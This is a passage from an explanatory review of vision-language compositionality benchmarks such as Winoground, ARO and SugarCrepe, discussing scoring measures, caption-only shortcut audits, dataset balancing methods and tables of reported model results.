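| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | – |

The best earlier result was a group score of 58.75%, from GPT-4V with tuned prompts. GPT-4.1 beats that on the ordinary group score, but SigLIP-B16 beats it only on the changed measure, where its 67% is 17 points above chance.

Zhu and colleagues also call GPT-4.1's 91.38% on GroupMatch the first result above human performance, but the human figure of 85.5% is a group score. Every item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so the crowd workers would have got at least 85.5% on GroupMatch and probably more. On the group score, GPT-4.1 is still about 16 points behind them.

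Test-Time Matching also makes it harder to say what the original model could do. In one experiment, the researchers regrouped What's Up photos into left-right pairs. CLIP-B32's GroupMatch score started at 40.78%, below chance, and rose to 95.87%. Most of its initial matchings were wrong, but presumably the ones with the largest margins were mostly right. Since every item tests the same left-right distinction, a few correct examples may be enough for the model to learn the rule. The final score shows that CLIP can learn this distinction from unlabelled test items, but not that it was already using it.

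Another weakness of GroupMatch is that its result can depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose a model gives both matching pairs a 60% probability of "yes", and gives the mismatched pairs 99% and 20%. The matching pairs have the higher total, 1.20 against 1.19. But if the researcher converts the probabilities to log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the mismatched pairs have a much higher total. The text, image and group scores don't change because they use only the order of the scores.

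### Does it help to know that the matching is one-to-one?

When each caption must go to a different image, a model that strongly favors the correct caption for one image can get the other by elimination. This helps only a little. When Zhu and colleagues instead let each image take its higher-scoring caption independently, so that both could end up with the same one, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5% for CLIP-B16 and from 67.0% to 62.0% for SigLIP-B16. Most of the jump from SigLIP's group score of 10.25% to 67.0% therefore comes from no longer requiring four correct comparisons per item.

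Knowing which two captions are competing seems to matter more. Anudeep and Poddar's correction, which raised CLIP's group score from 9% to 31%, works only with the item's own two captions. When they used the average of an unrelated pair instead, the group score fell to 7%. A search engine wouldn't have information about which caption is the closest competitor.

Zhu and colleagues also tried matching all of Winoground's images and captions at once, without saying which belonged to the same item. SigLIP-B16 matched 44.38% of the images correctly. They point out that this is far above its group score of 10.25%, but it isn't evidence of binding, because a model that always found the right item from the objects in the photo and then guessed between its two captions would get about 50%.

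Zhu and colleagues seem to have changed their minds about what the gap between the two measures means. In the version they submitted for review, they wrote that there was nothing wrong with the group score and called the gap an "arbitrage opportunity". In the published version, they wrote that the group score imposes unnecessary constraints. The earlier view seems closer to the truth, because the two measures test different things. The group score shows whether a model's scores are good enough, as they stand, to rank images and captions, which a search engine needs to do. GroupMatch shows whether the scores contain any information about which caption goes with which image, so it is the better test of whether a model detects the difference at all.

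### Winoground scores since 2022

On the ordinary group score, generative models have improved a great deal, while dual encoders have barely moved.

| Year | Model | Text | Image | Group | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% | Thrush and colleagues |
| 2022 | VinVL (best of the first tests) | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.5% | Thrush and colleagues |
| 2023 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.5% | 50.5% | 36.5% | Bhattacharya |
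| 2025 | SCRAMBLe-Molmo-7B | 66.8% | 66.3% | 54.8% | Bhattacharya |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.75% | Zhu and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% | Bhattacharya |
| 2026 | The same, with scene-graph filtering | 76.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% | Bhattacharya |
| 2026 | SigLIP-2 SO400M (best of 22 dual encoders) | – | – | 15.2% | Delisle and Perona |
| – | Crowd workers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% | Thrush and colleagues |

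The generative models' text and image scores are also close, so the models don't seem to have CLIP's large image preference when researchers score their yes-or-no answers. Better image encoders alone don't explain the improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets its image features from CLIP ViT-L/14, yet Anudeep and Poddar measured a group score of 30.0% for LLaVA and 7.25% for that version of CLIP.

Scene-graph filtering is a prompting method. A parser breaks the caption into statements such as "dog, chasing, cat", and Qwen3-VL picks the ones relevant to the photo and uses them to decide whether the caption fits. The gain of 3.2 points is about 13 of the 400 items. Differences of that size between papers don't mean much, because the same model's score also varies from paper to paper. CLIP ViT-B/32 has scored 7.5%, 8.0% and 9.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has scored 27.5% and 30.0%.

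All the 2026 results in the table are for models with publicly available weights. The best commercial models of 2026 may well do better than GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

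## Which datasets can be solved from the captions alone?

Anyone can tell without seeing the photo that "the horse is eating the grass" is more likely to be the true caption than "the grass is eating the horse", and so can many language models. ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList have only one image per item, so their scoring doesn't penalize a model that ignores the image and picks the more plausible caption.

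Hsieh and colleagues found two kinds of text shortcut in these datasets. In some items the false caption is implausible, as in ARO's "a gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" and VL-CheckList's "the bush speaking in the garden". In others it isn't proper English, as in CREPE's "Right has word another word. There is a words."

Both problems come from writing false captions by rule. The true caption describes a real photo, so it describes something that happens. The program then changes it without checking that the result is plausible, and often without correcting the grammar. Swaps are especially likely to produce nonsense because many relations usually run one way. Animals eat plants, for example, and plates sit on tables. Swaps test binding most directly, and using the same words in both captions removes any clue from the words themselves. But the false caption can still be implausible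 or ungrammatical, so swaps often let a model find the true caption from the text alone.

### The precedent in FOIL-COCO

A similar problem had appeared earlier with FOIL-COCO, in which one noun in each false caption is wrong. Shekhar and colleagues trained a caption-only model that classified only 55.6% of the captions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions* (Madhyastha, Wang and Specia, 2018) reports 85.1% for a caption-only model of the same general type, a network that reads the words in order. A simpler model that received only a list of the caption's words got 89.3%, not far below the human score of 92.9%. Adding standard image features to the simpler model didn't help.

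Madhyastha and colleagues also found that the wrong noun was the word that mattered most to that model's decisions in 96.6% of cases. This suggests that certain nouns appeared more often as replacements than in true captions, so a model could learn to associate them with false captions. A language model not trained on FOIL-COCO might not detect the replacements, because a caption containing "ball" can be both plausible and grammatical. The researchers found no such bias in versions of the dataset that replaced verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

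The difference between 55.6% and 85.1% shows that any blind test can make a biased dataset look unbiased if the blind model is weak.

### Three audits

Hsieh and colleagues tested two blind models, which scored captions without seeing the image and picked the highest-scoring one. They used Vera, a language model trained to estimate how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On nine of ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, a blind model beat all 17 versions of CLIP tested. The exception was VL-CheckList's object test, where Vera scored 82.5% and the best CLIP model scored 87.9%. Vera scored 74.0% on VL-CheckList's attribute test and 85.7% on its relation test.

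Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, tested ARO with the smallest version of GPT-2, which is about as large as the text half of a typical vision-language model. They chose the caption with the lowest perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a caption *C* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the logarithm of the perplexity is the average surprise per token:

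log PP(*C*) = −(1/(*n* − 1)) ∑ₖ₌₂ⁿ log *P*(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)

GPT-2 would probably rate "the plate is on the table" as more likely than "the table is on the plate", so it would choose the first caption. It chose correctly 76.6% of the time on attribution, 85.1% on relations, and more than 95% on word order.

Lin and colleagues tested three other language models, including OPT-2.7B. They also gave BLIP random noise in place of the photo and calculated the probability of each caption as usual. This makes it possible to compare BLIP's results with and without the photo.

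The table combines the three audits' results on ARO. The results for CLIP, BLIP's matching head and GPT-2 come from Wu and colleagues, those for Vera and the grammar checker from Hsieh and colleagues, and the rest from Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Sees the photo? | Attribution | Relations | Word order, MS-COCO | Word order, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
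| CLIP | Yes | 61.4% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| BLIP, matching head | Yes | 88.6% | 53.4% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| BLIP, caption probability | Yes | 95.3% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| BLIP, caption probability | No, noise instead | 80.7% | 87.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Vera | No | 82.6% | 61.7% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Grammar checker | No | 58.4% | 59.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| GPT-2 | No | 76.6% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
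| OPT-2.7B | No | 79.8% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

On relations, BLIP scored 87.6% with noise in place of the photo and 89.1% with the photo, a gain of only 1.5 points. The 89.1% is therefore very weak evidence that BLIP can identify who is doing what in a picture. On attribution, the photo added 14.6 points, which is better evidence that BLIP was using the image.

The text shortcuts cast much more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP scored only about 60% on relations, even though most of the items can be answered from the captions alone. A shortcut can't explain that low score, because using it would have raised the score.

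### When a language prior helps and when it hurts

BLIP's two scoring methods give very different results on relations, 53.4% and 89.1%. Lin and colleagues explain why caption probabilities do so well on ARO with Bayes' rule. For a given image *I*,

*P*(*C* | *I*) ∝ *P*(*I* | *C*) × *P*(*C*)

The first factor measures how well the image fits the caption. The second is the language prior, which is how likely the caption is without an image. Since the prior is the same for every image, it favors the same captions whichever image is shown.

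Lin and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, the false captions are unlikely sentences, such as "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads". The prior favors the true caption, so keeping the prior improves a model's score. In the second, the false captions are about as natural as the true ones. Keeping the prior can then lower the score, because it favors the more common caption even if that caption doesn't match the photo.

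They place ARO's word-order test in the first scenario and Winoground in the second. With caption probability as the score, BLIP gets 99.5% on ARO's Flickr30k captions but a text score of 27.5% on Winoground, where guessing gives 25%. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of how well BLIP understands sentences about pictures.

LLaVA, which is built on a much larger language model, can also do well on caption tests using the captions alone. *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2023) replaced the photos in existing tests with random noise. CLIP's accuracy fell almost to chance, while LLaVA's barely changed.

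Ma, Li and Liang also tested LLaVA on 507 photos from Flickr30k. It scored the original caption above shuffled versions 98.6% of the time. But for a photo of an elderly woman sitting near a bicycle, it scored the true caption below a sentence about two giraffes eating grass. They then cut the true captions down to lists of their nouns and adjectives, and compared each list with two fluent captions from unrelated photos. LLaVA ranked the matching list first only 27.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These models are clearly sensitive to word order, so they don't show bag-of-words behaviour, but that sensitivity doesn't show that they can match a sentence to a picture.

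### Ranking the datasets

The number of captions per item varies, so blind models' raw scores aren't directly comparable across datasets. The next table shows the best blind model's score in the three audits, rescaled so that random guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. The last column gives the best result among Hsieh and colleagues' 17 CLIP models.

| Test | Chance | Best blind score | Distance from guessing to perfect | Best CLIP score |
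|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20% | 99.1% (BLIP with noise) | 99% | 52.5% |
| ARO, word order (MS-COCO) | 20% | 98.6% (BLIP with noise) | 98% | 44.9% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 87.6% (BLIP with noise) | 75% | 53.9% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 85.7% (Vera) | 71% | 77.0% |
| ARO, attribution | 50% | 84.5% (three language models combined) | 69% | 63.4% |
| CREPE, swaps | 16.7% | 72.7% (OPT-2.7B) | 67% | 32.7% |
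| VL-CheckList, objects | 50% | 82.5% (Vera) | 65% | 87.9% |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7% | 66.2% (Vera) | 59% | 31.3% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50% | 74.0% (Vera) | 48% | 70.4% |
| CREPE, replacements | 16.7% | 55.4% (BLIP with noise) | 46% | 27.6% |

Shuffled captions are the easiest to solve without the images, since almost any language model can recognize scrambled English. Relation tests come next, probably because so many relations are implausible in reverse. Even the tests at the bottom of the table have a serious problem, because a model that sees only the captions gets almost halfway to a perfect score.

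CREPE's negation test is probably easier to solve from the captions alone than the audits suggest. Hsieh and colleagues point out that the words "no" and "not" are enough to identify its false captions, such as "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish. There is no teddy bear." A rule that rejects any caption containing either word might therefore beat every blind model in the audits.

Winoground can't be solved from the captions alone, because each caption is true of one photo and false of the other. SugarCrepe has only one image per item, so Hsieh and colleagues tried to make its false captions as natural as the true ones, but BLIP still beats guessing without seeing the images. Udandarao and colleagues later audited 17 datasets for this kind of bias.

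### Why one blind model is not enough

The audits sometimes disagree sharply. On ARO's relations test, Vera scored 61.7% and GPT-2 scored 85.1%, so someone who used only Vera would conclude that the test's text shortcut is fairly small.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers calculated their averages. Hsieh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report almost identical attribution scores for what appears to be the same CLIP model (61.3% and 61.4%), but very different relation scores (51.1% and 59.8%). The higher relation score is close to what Yuksekgonul and colleagues got by weighting every relation equally. If Hsieh and colleagues weighted every item equally instead, "left of" and "right of" would make up almost two-thirds of their average. Captions about left and right rarely help a blind model. If Vera scored at chance on those items, it would need about 83% on the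 rest to reach 61.7% overall, which would put it close to GPT-2.

This would also mean that the relation test is really two tests. For most of its relations, a model can often get the answer from the captions alone. For left and right it probably can't, and the vision-language models did no better than guessing on those items, although left and right may also be harder for them to learn.

Other disagreements are harder to explain this way. On VL-CheckList's objects, Vera scored 82.5% and the language model BART 52.0%. Perplexity depends heavily on how common the words are, so a caption with a common but wrong word can score better than one with an unusual but correct word, whereas Vera was trained specifically to judge plausibility. On ARO's word-order tests, Vera did much worse than GPT-2.

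Vera and OPT-2.7B differ most on CREPE's negation test, where Vera scored 66.2% and OPT-2.7B scored 5.0%, far below the 16.7% expected from guessing. OPT-2.7B probably scored so low because the negated captions often repeat words. Once a caption has mentioned a teddy bear, a second mention is easy to predict. This lowers the average surprise per token and can make OPT-2.7B rate the wrong caption as more likely. The captions can therefore contain clues to the right answer even though OPT-2.7B scored below chance.

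A blind model's score is thus a lower bound on how much the captions reveal. A high score proves that a text shortcut exists, but a low score may only mean that the model failed to use one.

One recent dataset shows how easily an audit can be too reassuring. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) introduced COMPASS in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, using GPT-4o mini to suggest replacements for single objects, attributes or relations in captions. To check for text shortcuts, they took the false caption whose GPT-2 perplexity was closest to the true caption's. They then compared the perplexities of the true and false captions as groups, on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to be higher and 1 means the groups don't overlap. The difference was 0.06 to 0.10 for objects and attributes and about 0.26 for relations. They concluded that the true captions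 and the false object and attribute captions were linguistically indistinguishable.

This doesn't follow, because they compared all the true captions with all the false ones, rather than each true caption with its own false version. Perplexity varies a lot between photos' captions, but a one-word edit may change it only slightly. If every false caption were slightly more surprising than the true caption it came from, the two groups would still overlap almost completely, but GPT-2 could get every item right. Testing how often GPT-2 picks the true caption would have been more informative.

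### Do current models still answer from the text?

The 2026 tests of newer models mostly use questions about images rather than pairs of captions, so they are only indirect evidence about datasets like ARO. They do show that many image tests can still be partly solved from the text alone. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model answered correctly for 2,190 of them (46%).

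In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They often described details of images they had never received.

That figure somewhat exaggerates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But Asadi and colleagues describe these as four-option questions, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.1 therefore kept about 45% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test meant to require vision.

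Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray dataset, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same dataset, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with FOIL-COCO, a blind model trained on the dataset could learn patterns that would be hard to find by reading the questions.

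They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks, but many of the removed questions may have needed the image, because models can guess correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 58% of the time. The filter can also leave a biased set. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, which has five options per question, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The remaining questions were ones it had answered wrong without the image, and it may often have made the same mistake with the image.

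Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They collected 540 images from 21 existing datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each one. Without the images, six open-weight models answered only about 1% to 9% of these questions correctly. Even on the original questions from the source datasets, the same models scored only 5% to 9% without the images, compared with 40% to 69% with them.

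The format probably explains much of the contrast. The models in this test had to produce their own answers, whereas a caption test gives them every option, often only two, so they can compare the options and rule out implausible ones. The low scores therefore show that open-ended questions can make a model depend on the image, but they aren't evidence that current models would do badly on ARO without the photos. Singla and colleagues also didn't run the commercial models without images, partly because of the cost, and those models might have guessed better.

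Results also depend on how researchers remove the image. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images, so its score is a poor measure of how well it could have guessed. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA did worse on text-only exam questions than Vicuna, the language model it was built from. A vision-language model without its image can therefore miss clues that a plain language model would find, although BLIP with noise did better than the plain language models on ARO's relations. An audit of a caption dataset would ideally include both kinds of model.

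## Did SugarCrepe remove the text shortcut?

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to replace the datasets that their text-only models had beaten. They mostly removed the two clues they measured, plausibility and grammar. Other clues remained, and a model given only the captions still averages 82.4% across SugarCrepe's seven subsets.

### Writing natural false captions

The true captions come from MS-COCO. In the first stage, ChatGPT edited each one, with instructions to keep it fluent, grammatical and logical. For a swap, it first had to check whether the caption contained two elements that could sensibly be exchanged. One caption reads "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant". CREPE's rules turn this into "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", whereas ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".

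In the second stage, the researchers compared the new captions with the photos and removed any that were still true. For example, if ChatGPT replaces "child" with "girl" in "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", the child in the photo may well be a girl.

These steps improved the captions. In a comparison of 100 swaps, a human rater found ChatGPT's version more sensible in 68 cases and the rule-based version more sensible in four. Hsieh and colleagues also left out shuffled and negated captions, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

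The finished dataset has 7,512 items. The false caption replaces an element in 3,846, adds one in 2,754, and swaps two in only 912 (12%). An overall SugarCrepe score therefore mostly measures whether a model detects a wrong or extra element in the caption, and is weak evidence about binding.

### Balancing the set

The third stage, adversarial refinement, removes items until two text-only models can do no better than guess. One is Vera, which rates plausibility, and the other is the grammar checker from the earlier audit. The procedure has four steps:

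1. For each item, subtract each model's score for the false caption from its score for the true one. This gives a plausibility gap and a grammar gap, each between −1 and 1. A positive gap means that the model would pick the true caption.
2. Plot the items on a square, with one gap on each axis, and divide it into a grid of 100 by 100 cells.
3. Pair each cell with the one directly opposite it through the center, where both gaps have the reverse sign.
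4. Keep all the items in the emptier cell of each pair, and an equal number chosen at random from the fuller one.

Here is a made-up example with eight items and a grid of only four cells:

| Item | Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.3 | No |
| B | +0.4 | +0.2 | Yes |
| C | +0.3 | +0.5 | No |
| D | +0.2 | +0.1 | No |
| E | −0.3 | −0.2 | Yes |
| F | +0.5 | −0.1 | No |
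| G | +0.1 | −0.4 | Yes |
| H | −0.2 | +0.3 | Yes |

Items A to D each have two positive gaps, and only E has two negative ones, so the procedure keeps E and one of the four, here B. F and G share a cell, and H is alone in the opposite cell, so the procedure keeps H and either F or G. Before filtering, the plausibility model picks the true caption in six of the eight items and the grammar model in five. After filtering, each model picks the true caption in two of the four remaining items.

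The finer grid also matches the size of the gaps, so each item with a large positive gap has a counterpart with a similarly large negative one. Even a weighted sum of the two gaps would therefore pick the true caption only about half the time.

But the balancing removes only the differences that the two models detect. Suppose the false caption is longer than the true one in all eight items. Someone who always picks the shorter caption gets eight out of eight before the balancing and four out of four after it.

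On the finished dataset, Vera scores about 49% and the grammar checker exactly 50% on every subset. Hsieh and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the earlier attacks no longer work. But the balancing forces these two models to score about 50%, so their scores can't show whether a different blind model would do better. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a model might exploit clues other than the two they identified.

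### What other blind models score

Udandarao and colleagues tested this in their audit of 17 datasets. They ran the language model LLaMA2-13B on 12 of the datasets and published detailed scores for SugarCrepe, VALSE and VL-CheckList. They also trained a small captioning model, BlindCap, on web images and captions, then fine-tuned it on MS-COCO. During the test, BlindCap saw only the captions.

A language model can score a caption by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, or by taking their average, as perplexity does. The total favors short captions, because every extra token lowers it. The average has no such penalty, and it can favor a longer caption if the extra words are easy to predict.

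For example, adding an element turns "An elephant standing under the shade of a tree" into "An elephant and a squirrel standing under the shade of a tree". Suppose the first caption has nine tokens and a total of −27, and the three extra tokens bring the second caption's total to −33. The first caption has the higher total, but the second has the higher average, −2.75 against −3.

The choice makes a large difference on SugarCrepe:

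| Subset | Items | CLIP | LLaMA, total | LLaMA, average | BlindCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| Replace attribute | 788 | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Swap objects | 246 | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Swap attributes | 666 | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Add object | 2,062 | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.8% |
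| Add attribute | 692 | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.3% |
| Mean of the seven | | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Caption length is nearly enough to solve the "add" subsets, because adding something to a caption almost always makes it longer. Choosing captions by LLaMA's total score is right on 92% to 94% of these items. Using its average score is right on only 16.3% of the added-object items, but this also indicates a shortcut, since choosing the other caption each time would be right 83.7% of the time. BlindCap uses the average and still gets 98% to 99%, so length can't be the only clue. The instructions given to ChatGPT asked for added attributes to be "plausible but uncommon", which may have provided another.

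The "add" subsets also account for most of BlindCap's lead over CLIP. Without them, BlindCap averages 76.0% and CLIP 73.1%. CLIP is well ahead on replaced objects, where recognizing what is in the photo helps most.

The swap results are more worrying for anyone studying binding. BlindCap gets 78.4% on swapped attributes and 74.4% on swapped objects, while the best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested got 74.9% and 67.5%. A vision-language model could therefore beat all of those CLIP models on swaps without binding anything. CLIP's low scores are still informative, as they are on ARO.

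ChatGPT's swaps can make sense but describe a less usual scene than the original caption. For example, it turned "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" into "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". Both captions are fluent and describe possible scenes, but one player with several spectators is more familiar.

Another possible clue is that people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT edited the false ones. Fine-tuning BlindCap on MS-COCO raised its score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%, which suggests that learning the style of MS-COCO's annotators helps with those captions. Fine-tuning changed the score on swaps by less than a point, so the clues in the swap captions are probably more general.

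Blind models also beat CLIP on average on the other two datasets, VALSE and VL-CheckList, but not in every category. On VALSE, LLaMA's best average is 65.4% and CLIP's is 64.0%. LLaMA gets 88.6% when the false caption swaps the participants in an action, compared with CLIP's 68.6%, but no blind model gets more than 51.0% on counting small numbers of things, where CLIP gets 62.5%. On VL-CheckList, the best blind average is 79.2% and CLIP's is 71.6%. Blind models do best on relations (88.1% against CLIP's 64.1%) but worse than CLIP on objects (73.7% against 82.8%).

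### Balancing against one model doesn't protect against another

Udandarao and colleagues also tested the grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used to balance SugarCrepe. It averaged 52.7% on the dataset, but two other models from the same family averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL averaged 79.5%.

The two related models were trained to judge whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, so it is surprising that they can tell true captions from false ones. They may mostly be responding to caption length. The better of the two gets 96.6% on added objects but 63.1% on replaced relations. If it does equally well on added attributes, its mean on the other five subsets is about 57%.

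Flan-T5-XL shows how much the result of a blind test depends on the scoring method. When Lin and colleagues tested the model using the average per token, it got 51.4% on replacements, 57.6% on swaps and 40.9% on additions. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the text shortcut had almost gone.

Udandarao and colleagues argue that filtering can't solve the problem because another model will always find a new difference. This seems right in practice for datasets with one photo per item, but it isn't logically necessary. If the process that produced the true captions were equally likely to have produced the false ones, no blind model could do better than chance. Balancing after the fact can't guarantee this, because it only evens out the differences that someone thought to measure.

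### Is SugarCrepe better than ARO?

SugarCrepe reduced the text shortcut, but how much depends on which model is tested without the image. Vera's score fell to chance, but only because Vera was used to balance the dataset. OPT-2.7B is a fairer test because it was not used for balancing. It scored 80% to 85% on ARO's relation and attribution tests and 66.6% on SugarCrepe's swaps. When random noise replaced the photo, BLIP's score fell less, from above 80% on both ARO tests to 77.1% on SugarCrepe.

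BLIP's score also depends more on the photo in SugarCrepe than in ARO. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the real photo raises the score from 77.1% to 91.0%, which removes about 60% of the blind version's errors. On ARO's relations, it removes only about 12%.

Lin and colleagues also tried to remove BLIP's language prior, by dividing the caption's probability given the photo by a power of its probability without it:

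*P*(*C* | *I*) / *P*(*C*)^α

The value of α sets how much of the prior is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Lin and colleagues treat SugarCrepe as a dataset on which the prior can hurt, because its false captions are realistic. In their tests, however, removing the whole prior lowered BLIP's score on replacements from 93.3% to 83.2%, while a tuned α raised it to 95.1%. If the true and false captions were equally likely without the photo, removing the whole prior should in theory have worked best. The drop suggests that the prior was still helping BLIP pick the true captions.

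*ConMe* (2024) also objects that the balancing considers only the text. A false caption can be plausible in general but obviously wrong for a particular photo, which may be why even LLaVA-1.5-7B gets about 95% on a sample of the replaced-object items. Such items are easy because of the photo, not because the text gives away the answer, so better balancing wouldn't make them harder.

### What the auditors recommend

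Udandarao and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Take the true and false captions from the same source, so that people write both or a model generates both.
- Use several true or false captions per image.
- Make models match several captions to several images, as in Winoground's group score.
- Don't rely on filtering with a single model. (Hsieh and colleagues used two, but the same objection applies.)

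The third recommendation is the strongest protection against text shortcuts, and Delisle and Perona follow it in CompoSET.

Adding more false captions is a much weaker fix. It lowers the score from random guessing but doesn't make the false captions any more natural. In CREPE, each item has five false captions, and the text-only model OPT-2.7B still scored 72.7% on the swap items.

Adding a second true caption can do more, because a model must then match the image to two different wordings of the same scene. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) does this for five of SugarCrepe's subsets. One photo has the true captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and a false caption that places them "far from the water". A model passes only if it scores both true captions above the false one, which random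 guessing achieves a third of the time.

The language model Mistral 7B generated the new captions. A second copy, with different instructions, checked that the meaning was the same and sent back any that failed. Two experts then corrected the remaining errors. The resulting dataset has 4,757 items, including 911 swaps. Dumpala and colleagues dropped the "add" subsets because they also wanted a text-only test, and a reader may need the photo to tell that an added detail is false. This also removed the subsets that could nearly be solved using caption length.

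The second caption changes how models rank. On swapped attributes, ALBEF, a fusion model, scored 69.3% to CLIP's 65.0% on SugarCrepe, but 36.8% to CLIP's 45.2% on SugarCrepe++. The 36.8% is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people got 96.7%. ALBEF may have partly relied on recognizing the original MS-COCO wording, which wouldn't help with Mistral's paraphrase, or it may just be bad at matching paraphrases to photos. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) also found that adding reworded captions that were still true lowered CLIP's performance by 12.9%.

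But SugarCrepe++ has its own text shortcut. Two of the three captions for each photo mean the same thing, so a reader who sees all three can pick out the false one without the photo. People shown only the captions did this 93% to 98% of the time. CLIP can't use this shortcut because it scores each caption separately, but a generative model could if the prompt listed all three. Showing the model one caption at a time would prevent this.

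The text-only test measures how often a model's text encoder places the two true captions closer to each other than either is to the false one. CLIP's encoder did so for only 19.7% of object swaps, where guessing would give 33.3%. The false caption reuses the words of the original, so the encoder seems to respond more to shared words than to meaning.

### How later datasets check their captions

Gandhi and colleagues judged SugarCrepe's three-stage method infeasible for the later COMPASS dataset because it has hundreds of thousands of image-caption pairs. They relied instead on comparing perplexities, which can miss small but consistent differences within pairs.

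*DatBench* (2026), a collection of questions about images, uses far more models to look for text shortcuts. It tested all 27 models in the study without the images, then removed questions that models could still answer. This is better than relying on one filter, but lucky guesses would be an even bigger problem with caption pairs than they were for Asadi and colleagues' filter. With 27 models and only two captions to choose from, removing every item that any model got right would leave almost no items. Researchers would need to check whether more models got each item right than expected by chance.

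Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, tried to prevent the shortcut when writing the captions. A program fills in a template with objects and their colors or positions to make a caption such as "a monitor to the left of a bicycle on a white background", and an image generator draws the scene. Swapping two colors or two objects gives a false caption of the same length and form, so both captions come from the same source, as Udandarao and colleagues recommend. In a second version, the language model Gemma 3 rewrites the true caption in more natural English before the swap.

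Sbrolli and colleagues then asked Gemma 3 to pick the true caption without seeing the image. It was right 51.2% of the time with two objects and 17.4% with three, where guessing gives 50% and 16.7%. They conclude that the dataset is free of linguistic artifacts, but testing one model without images can't establish that, especially since they only prompted it. BlindCap did well on SugarCrepe after training on captions, and a similar model might do better than Gemma 3 on this dataset.

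Filtering the images could also reintroduce a text shortcut. Automatic checks discarded images in which the generator had drawn the wrong objects, colors or positions, which eliminated most scenes. The generator had trouble with unusual colors and tended to place things "over" rather than "under" each other. If it also draws a lamp on a table more reliably than a table on a lamp, the surviving true captions will tend to describe the more ordinary arrangement. Gemma's near-chance score suggests that any such effect is small, but training a blind model on some of the surviving captions would be a stronger test.

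## Does training on swapped captions teach binding?

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on MS-COCO photos and captions to make it more sensitive to word order. They changed CLIP's usual training in two ways. First, a program generated up to five false versions of each caption by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases, and they added one of these to the batch on each pass through the data. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" could become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". Second, for each photo in the batch, they added one of the three most similar photos, along with its captions.

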